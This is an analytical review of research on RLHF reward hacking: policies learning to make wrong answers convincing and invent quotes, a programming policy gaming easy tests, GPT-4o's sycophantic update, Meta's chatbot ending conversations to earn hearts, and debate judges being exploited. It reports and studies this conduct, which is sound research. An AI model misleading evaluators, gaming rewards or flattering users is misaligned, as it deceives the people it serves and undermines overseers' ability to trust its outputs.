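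During training in this study, the reward came from reward models or simple tests. The people who were misled judged only the finished models, so the policy never received their feedback.

### Wrong answers that look right

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a question and two possible answers. The policy had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed every test for the problem to count as correct. Problems had 34 tests on average.

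Wen and colleagues trained three policies, two for reading and one for programming, starting from models with 7 billion parameters. One reading policy trained against a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors ask a question and vote for one of two answers. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

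The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

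| Task | Source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

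Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the policy, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

With the first reward model, readers were wrong about 58.5% of answers after training, up from 42.9%. That is worse than chance, although the study counted "unsure" as a rejection, which may explain part of the error rate. Approval of all answers rose by only 6 percentage points in this run. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, readers must also have rejected roughly 10 percentage points more of the *correct* answers. Training seems to have made the wrong answers more convincing and answers in general harder to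 judge.

This may be because training changed how the model defended wrong answers. Before training, it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, it argued more consistently and invented more believable quotes and statistics.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased far less than it had under the flawed rewards. So those rewards were probably responsible for the larger increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

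### A script copied from its raters

The programming reward is a scripted annotator, but Wen and colleagues modeled its error on that of real evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and seldom tried large or complicated inputs. The script imitates this habit by using only the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Verdicts based on the full set of tests correlated with evaluators' at only 0.49.

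The exploit learned against the script also worked on people. Some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, which the policy had never seen. In one example, the trained policy's wrong program passed the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the starting model's wrong program failed the evaluator's tests despite passing 58% of the full set. The trained policy's wrong programs also tended to have fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

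Part of this could happen even if the policy had learned nothing about evaluators. A policy that gets better at easy cases will make most of its remaining mistakes on hard ones, which people are less likely to check, so they would approve a larger share of its wrong programs. The 27% example is evidence against this explanation, but Wen and colleagues picked it as an illustration. The group of evaluators was also small, and the increase in their errors was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

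The study also tested a remedy that worked well on a planted fault but poorly on an unplanted one. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared, and had built a probe that detected the flawed code from the model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance. When Wen and colleagues adapted it for their own programming policy, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a trigger puts the model into a distinct internal state, whereas a policy that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong.

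### The missing stories

The evidence for the reading result is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran that task, intending to build on it, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In about 98% of cases, a trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, whatever the question. The starting model that came with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

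Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage. Some cutting was necessary because the policy was based on Llama 2, but that model can read up to 4,096 tokens, more than eight times as many. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as lacking that information. These are rough estimates, but GPT-4o could answer more than 90% of the questions when given the full story.

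The reward model had even less information. It was given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. So the policy usually couldn't find the correct answer, and it would have earned little extra reward for finding it.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer inputs. They also told the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. As a check, they ran the new model and instructions with the story cut and hidden as before.

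| Policy and instructions | Stories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly |
| New | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Accuracy stayed near chance, without the original pattern |
| New | Full for both | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

In the last row, the policy earned more reward by becoming more accurate, which is the reverse of the original finding. A training curve in the appendix shows different figures, with accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. The final accuracy is much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Because the starting accuracy is well below 50%, some early responses probably contained no usable answer, and part of the gain probably came from learning the format.

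The middle row is harder to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the exploitation was "entirely due to" the missing information. The original pattern disappeared in that run even though the information was still missing. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove it, but the researchers didn't test the two changes separately.

They defined exploitation as rising reward together with falling accuracy, but the accuracy of a policy that guesses between two answers is already near 50% and can't fall much further. If the policy's reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, it is still gaining from an error in the feedback.

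The re-examination is also limited to one of the three training setups, the reading task with the general reward model. It didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have found the new policy's remaining wrong answers more or less convincing. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

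The evaluators approved more wrong answers, whatever the cause. The study therefore still supports the weak conclusion that a policy trained on a flawed stand-in can come to mislead people who took no part in the training. It provides much weaker evidence about how often standard RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

### Is a rater without the story realistic?

Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from the original researchers, Wen and colleagues, who say they deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer they rate, so a reward model that never sees the story imitates them realistically. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that nobody prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving.

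Their own data give the argument some support. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, but readers had only three. Even before the model was trained on feedback, they misjudged more than 40% of answers, so the time limit had left them only slightly more accurate than chance.

But a rater who seldom checks can have a very different effect from one who never does. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one that relies on an invented quote. In a share $c$ of comparisons, the rater checks the story and picks the correct answer. In the rest, the rater goes by how the answers sound and picks the wrong one with probability $q$. The wrong answer then wins with probability $q(1-c)$, and the correct one is favored if

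$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

If the two answers sound equally good, $q$ is 0.5 and any checking favors the correct answer. With checks in only 10% of comparisons, the correct answer wins 55% of the time. At a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, that would raise a policy's accuracy from 50% to 88%, if the policy can tell which answer is correct. If invented quotes sound better and win 60% of unchecked comparisons, raters have to check at least one pair in six for the correct answer to win half of all comparisons, and 44% of pairs if invented quotes win 90% of unchecked comparisons.

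This calculation also assumes that the reward model can learn from the checks, which it can't do if it isn't given the story. Even if raters had read every word, the reward model couldn't have applied what they found to a new argument. Hiding the story from it therefore imitates a hurried rater and also throws away whatever that rater did find out.

Whether it is realistic to withhold a source from the reward model depends on whether the source is in the conversation. If a user pastes a document into a chat, the reward model normally has access to it too, so leaving it out looks like a bug. If an answer cites a paper that isn't in the conversation, a standard reward model receives only the citation. It would have trouble detecting unsupported citations even if raters had opened every paper, and Wen and colleagues' setup is a reasonable imitation of that case.

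Shortening the policy's own copy of the story is harder to defend, because it doesn't imitate any kind of rater. The policy had about a tenth of the passage and the evaluators had all of it, whereas the usual concern is about a model that has more information than the people rating it. Training software may well cut long inputs by default, but that default doesn't reflect human judgment.

Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. A reader therefore couldn't have worked out what had happened.

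A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge isn't missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned to exploit a weaker AI judge on math problems that the judge could read in full.

### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues say that training on feedback has already taught models in deployed products to mislead people. They attribute this to feedback from users, not from paid annotators, whose labels standard RLHF relies on.

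Annotators are paid to follow written guidelines and often compare answers to somebody else's questions, whereas users react to answers to their own questions, when they choose and by their own standards. A user who wants reassurance can directly reward a reply that gives it. Williams and Carroll's simulated therapy chatbot also needed the reward to come from the person who received the reply in order to single out susceptible users.

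Annotators have some of the same weaknesses as users. Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Voters on public comparison sites resemble both groups, because they write their own questions but compare two anonymous answers side by side. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on such votes, so their study isn't purely about annotators.

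### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,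 OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

This account is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI didn't report a comparison of the same model trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

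OpenAI in effect used users' approval both to train the model and to check the result. Such a trial can't show that users are too fond of flattery, just as *AlpacaFarm*'s win rates couldn't show that raters were too fond of long answers. The expert testers were better placed to notice a problem because they compared the model with a written standard of behavior, rather than only reporting whether they enjoyed talking to it.

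### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

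Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, counting every message without a heart as a negative. Across ten earlier chatbots not trained to get hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
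|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a second reward model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and predicts which answers annotators would prefer. This score fell as the chatbot became more popular with users. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the drop of 0.25 points in the last row means that annotators would choose the new version's answer over the original's about 44% of the time. The large percentage rise in hearts amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 messages.

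The goodbyes are a clear case of exploitation. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes tried to end conversations that the user hadn't finished. It answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated cheerful farewells. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before.

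But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have added about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer and more enthusiastic tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The warmer tone is less clearly exploitation, because people who want company may really prefer a warmer chatbot.

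Han and colleagues also did not measure whether the new versions misled anyone, but they found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Optimizing for that model's score alone would have done little to keep the chatbot accurate, which is one reason they combined the score with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The experiment also shows how a stand-in can fail even if it predicts people well. The correlation of 0.95 was measured on chatbots that hadn't been optimized against the reward model. It showed that the model could rank ordinary chatbots, but not that a chatbot trained to raise the score would start saying goodbye to people in the middle of a conversation.

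### Tuning to public votes

Developers also compete on LMArena, which ranks models by the votes they win. The programmer Simon Willison records in *Llama 4* that when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. Meta had released a different version of Maverick for people to download.

LMArena then said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, in which it tended to give longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. AiNews reported that the ordinary version of Maverick ranked below several older models,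 including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta said it routinely experiments with different versions. The site's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, and the entry had "experimental" in its name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

Developers can also optimize for voters' preferences without any training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site's main leaderboard before making a single model public. Picking the highest-scoring variant is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would make the winner's score about two standard errors too high. New votes would correct that error, but a variant that was better at pleasing voters would keep its advantage. LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims, including its figure for the share of open models,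 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The Maverick case is good evidence that a developer can raise a model's standing with real voters by changing its style, but weak evidence about misleading people. The votes don't show whether the more popular answers were less accurate, and Meta didn't explain how it had customized the model. Wen and colleagues' second reading policy connects public votes to convincing wrong answers, but Chandna and colleagues got the opposite result in that setup once both models could read the story.

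## Do results from simulated debate judges hold for human judges?

A rater who reads only one persuasive answer may miss its errors. AI debate is meant to expose them by having a second model argue for a different answer. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads both sides and picks the answer that seems right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that holds, a model rewarded for winning debates should learn to argue for true answers, even on questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

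Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where nobody points out an answer's flaws to the rater.

Most debate experiments use a weaker language model as the judge. The long-term aim is for people to supervise models that know much more than they do, and a weak model judging a strong one imitates that gap and costs far less than using human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models.

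### People improved and most models didn't

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded early research into them and then gave up. People tend to favor arguments that fit what they already believe, so participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about this. Participants then chose between the two statements, read three short arguments from each side and chose again.

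Among the 92 people who judged debates this way, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The results for model judges were mixed. Of five larger models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three small open models all got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human judges but that its benefits may not extend to weaker AI judges.

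### Judges who start out right have more to lose

The people and the models had very different starting accuracies. The 92 people began below 50%, worse than chance, so they would have been expected to improve even if they had ignored the debate and guessed again. Two other groups, who read debates from the same set before discussing them with other judges, started near 50% and gained less. One group of 127 people went from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other, of 105 people, went from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, which raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the first group's sixteen.

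The larger models already knew most of the answers. A judge who is right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points and has plenty to lose. To see how much this matters, let $a$ be the judge's accuracy before the debate, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and $l$ the share of right answers that it overturns. Accuracy afterward is

$$a' = a(1-l) + (1-a)\,c$$

so debate helps only if $a < c/(c+l)$. The table gives these shares for people and for the five larger models.

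| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

If a judge switched answers at the same rates as these people, debate would stop helping once the judge's initial accuracy exceeded 69%. Such a judge starting at 85% would have fallen to 77%, slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4. So a model's accuracy can fall under conditions where people's rises, even if both respond to debate in the same way.

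The comparison is rough because most of these people were guessing, and someone who knows the answer is harder to talk out of it. The models also made few mistakes (Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong only 16 times), and these were probably not the same ones people made. Still, three of the five models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and all five gave up a smaller share of their right answers.

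Starting accuracy can't explain the small models' results. At the human rates, Gemma would have ended at about 70%, not 47.5%. Its main problem was a strong preference for whichever argument it read first. It was right in 68% of debates when the correct side came first and in 27% when that side came second.

### Believing something because the prompt says so

Carro and colleagues also tried to lower the models' starting accuracy to the human level. They told half of the model judges to hold the true general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the other half to hold the false one. The larger models then started between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant and not far from the ten points that people gained. The other three models hardly changed. With the starting points matched, whether the simulation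 predicted a benefit for people depended on the model.

Even so, a model given a belief in a prompt may not respond like a person who holds that belief. The models' first answers about the specific statements fit their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The prompt also asked the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective while staying open to strong arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict, so some of the results could reflect how a model balances them rather than whether an argument persuaded it.

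The debates may have made this worse. Each debater had to argue consistently with one of the two general beliefs, so the transcript made it clearer which specific statement fit the judge's assigned belief. GPT-5.2 judges with the false belief were right 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% afterward. They might have found the false side more convincing or become better at acting as someone with that belief would.

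For these reasons, the study is weak evidence that results fail to transfer between models and people. It is better evidence that "a weaker model judge" is too vague to predict the outcome, which depended on the model, what it already knew and how the researchers prompted it.

Human and simulated judges also differed when grouped. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, while panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a gain that could be chance. Panels of seven did no better, probably because copies of one model share most of their errors. Discussion after the debate didn't improve people's accuracy, but it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed several models. Those panels also mixed demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear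 which kind of variety helped.

### Planting the fault in the argument

An experimenter can write arguments designed to bring out errors that judges already make, instead of building an error into the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to keep returning to a fact from the opening (anchoring), rely on a logical fallacy, describe ordinary evidence in technical jargon, or simply be longer.

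Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. Side A was chosen by 66.9% of judges when it had the manipulated arguments and by 49.7% when side B had them. The average shift toward the manipulated side is half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people saw each one. The length estimate is also hard to interpret as a bias, because the longer version added a second relevant reason and more supporting facts, which may be why some people sided with it.

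People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Those who gave one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale were correct less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, accuracy rose to 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A remedy that gives confident judges more weight could therefore work on one set of debates and fail on another, even when all the judges are human.

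### What the screening did

Six language models judged the manipulated debates as simulated participants before any person saw them. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed theirs away from it. Otherwise, they generated and tested a new version.

The human result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on a model. A typical manipulation might have a smaller effect on people, or a similar one if models' reactions are a poor guide to human reactions. Showing people some of the rejected debates would have shown which is true.

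The researchers kept a debate only if at least one of the models' six verdicts moved the right way and none moved the wrong way. This screening guaranteed a large average shift for the models, at least 16.7 points, even if they had changed their verdicts at random.

In the full list of verdicts in an appendix, the models chose side A in 125 of 192 cases when side A had the manipulated arguments, and in 28 of 192 when side B had them. Measured the same way as for people, that is a shift of 25 points, about three times the human figure. But the screening guaranteed two-thirds of that shift, so we can't tell from these numbers whether models are easier to manipulate than people. Liu and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of models and people but dropped it as less central to the paper.

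The six models also differed from one another. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 23 of the 64 manipulated debates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4. A panel of six copies of Gemini would have rejected many of the debates that went on to the human study.

The four debates without manipulation allow a fairer comparison, because they didn't have to pass this test. People and models were about equally accurate on them, at 51% and 54%, but people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%). Each story had a fixed speaking order, so people may have favored the first speakers because they found their cases stronger, rather than because they spoke first.

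Order effects also vary among models. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored the second speaker when that speaker could reply to the first within each round. Gemma had the opposite preference in debates where both sides wrote at once. A simulation may therefore get even the direction of this bias wrong.

### Giving model judges human biographies

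A model that imitates particular people might be a better stand-in for human judges than a generic model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones, and could question the GPT-4o debaters. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, while it went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The researchers chose the debate participants from the consultancy group partly because they reasoned carefully, so some of debate's advantage may have come from the judges rather than the format.

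Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same claims. In one version, the prompt described a real participant's age, gender, education and politics, and listed that person's answers to a COVID-19 survey. In another, the prompt did not describe a participant.

With a description, the model judged debates much more accurately than the people it was supposed to imitate. Its agreement with them hardly changed. To interpret that agreement, we need to know how often two judges would agree if their errors were unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for people at 70.1% and a model at 78.5% the figure is

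$$0.701 \times 0.785 + 0.299 \times 0.215 \approx 0.61$$

| GPT-4o as debate judge | Accuracy | Agreement with people | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 69.8% | 67.9% | 58% |
| Description of a participant | 78.5% | 66.1% | 61% |

The plain model agreed with people about 10 points more often than it would have if their errors were unrelated, compared with only 5 points for the model with a biography. (The 78.5% accuracy is from debates in which the debaters also saw the biography. When they didn't, accuracy was 77.3%, which gives the same expected agreement.) Among skeptical participants, whose views the biographies should have helped most to capture, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%, though the drop could be due to chance.

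Biographies did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A useful comparison for all these figures would be how often two people with similar beliefs agree about the same claim. The model could also ask the debaters its own questions, so it may not have read the same arguments as the person it was imitating.

Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. They may be right, but the same accuracy makes the judges worse substitutes for people in an experiment. If simulated skeptics spot false claims more often than real skeptics do, a misleading debater would look less dangerous than it is. In *AlpacaFarm*, too, the annotators most useful for training a model were not the ones that best reproduced human feedback.

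In Carro and colleagues' study, prompted beliefs had almost the reverse effect, making simulated judges less accurate than people. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right only 13% of the time before the debate, whereas people who held a false belief were right 20% to 33% of the time, depending on the group. The two simulations may have erred in opposite directions because of their prompts. A biography gives the model a set of opinions that may have little to do with the claim, while Carro and colleagues' prompt gave it a belief that directly supported the wrong answer.

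### No policy trained against the human judges

In the studies by Carro's and Liu's teams, people judged debates that the models had already finished. In the study by Rahman's team, participants could ask questions and the debaters adapted their replies, but the debaters did not learn from one verdict for the next debate. None of the three studies trained a policy on people's verdicts.

Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average-case performance, not about the worst arguments a debater could find. Theoretical work suggests that a dishonest debater could win by steering the debate toward questions where the judge makes systematic errors. Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetorical tricks to use and didn't study whether training would lead models to discover them.

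Training could turn a modest weakness into a large one, as in the citation example. With the same KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), training would increase the frequency of a manipulation that wins 58.6% of the time against an equally good plain argument from 5% of arguments to 63%.

Models may also adapt to a judge without any training. Carro and colleagues (2025) described to each debating model a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own answer to a moral or otherwise subjective question, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge.

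Experiments that train debaters have used model judges. Carro and colleagues cite one in which reinforcement learning against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. It would be risky to assume either result holds for people, given how much the judges' responses varied even when the arguments were fixed.

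Training might also make debate safer, because the opponent can learn too. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's arguments, so the opponent never objected to the jargon or padding. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may have been more careful readers, but the difference suggests that an opponent who pointed out the trick could weaken its effect. It isn't known whether, with human judges, opponents would learn to expose such tricks faster than debaters learned to disguise them.

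## Do people stop being fooled as they gain experience with a model?

Even without an opponent to expose a trick, people might learn to spot it after seeing it often enough. A scripted annotator never does.

Experience can make raters harder or easier to fool. A rater who catches a model inventing a source may start checking, which would make the exploit temporary, while one who has found nothing wrong in fifty answers may stop checking, which would make it worse. In the earlier example where invented quotes win 90% of unchecked comparisons, raters have to check 44% of pairs to keep training from spreading the quotes, and experience could move their checking rate above or below that level.

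### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues designed their persuasion experiments mainly to find out which direction people change their minds in. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and general facts and said how sure they were. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers.

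The adviser was usually a chatbot, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the chatbot's answer.

| Experiment | Last question | Correct answers shown | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
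|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | n/a |

The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 US undergraduates, but about half of those in the third saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth recruited adults online, and 140 of them talked to a chatbot.

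Participants trusted an unreliable chatbot less when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce its influence. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be due to chance. Even with the answers, students in the first experiment followed the chatbot 61% of the time when it had always been wrong before. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of these questions.

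The third experiment is the most relevant to exploitation, because the chatbot always ended by arguing for a false answer. Showing people the correct answers cut the chatbot's success rate from 48% to 21% if it had always been wrong before then, but raised it from 38% to 67% if it had always been right. A policy that usually answers well but occasionally invents a source is more like the chatbot that had been right, so feedback may leave people more likely to be fooled by it.

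Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, which left little room for a perfect record to add trust. The increase to 90% in the last conversation wasn't statistically significant. But the chatbot was right more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared only conversations in which it was equally likely to be right, the share it persuaded rose from 74% to 90%, which was just significant. So a good record probably adds some trust.

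### Noticing errors without losing trust

People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the chatbot that was always right persuaded 83% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 53% for the one that was always wrong. Students also rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often. Yet in the fifth conversation they trusted both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

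The students had some reason for doubt, because their own beliefs were a poor check on the model. They were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence, so someone who judged a model by whether it agreed with them would often mark down correct answers.

Feedback also didn't help students tell why the chatbot had failed. In the first experiment, students who had seen it fail repeatedly thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

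The conversations were short, though, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment. All five took place in one session, and nobody earned more for answering correctly. Five conversations may be too few to learn a model's tendencies, especially if each is about a different subject.

### Weeks of checking the same model

Paid raters have more time and more reason to be careful. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimate again.

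The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The lists didn't help. After about 16 hours of research each, participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. One reason may be that the lists weren't very good. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would point a non-expert in the right direction.

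Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to do the task with web searches alone. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers did harm, but people could clearly find the correct answers without them.

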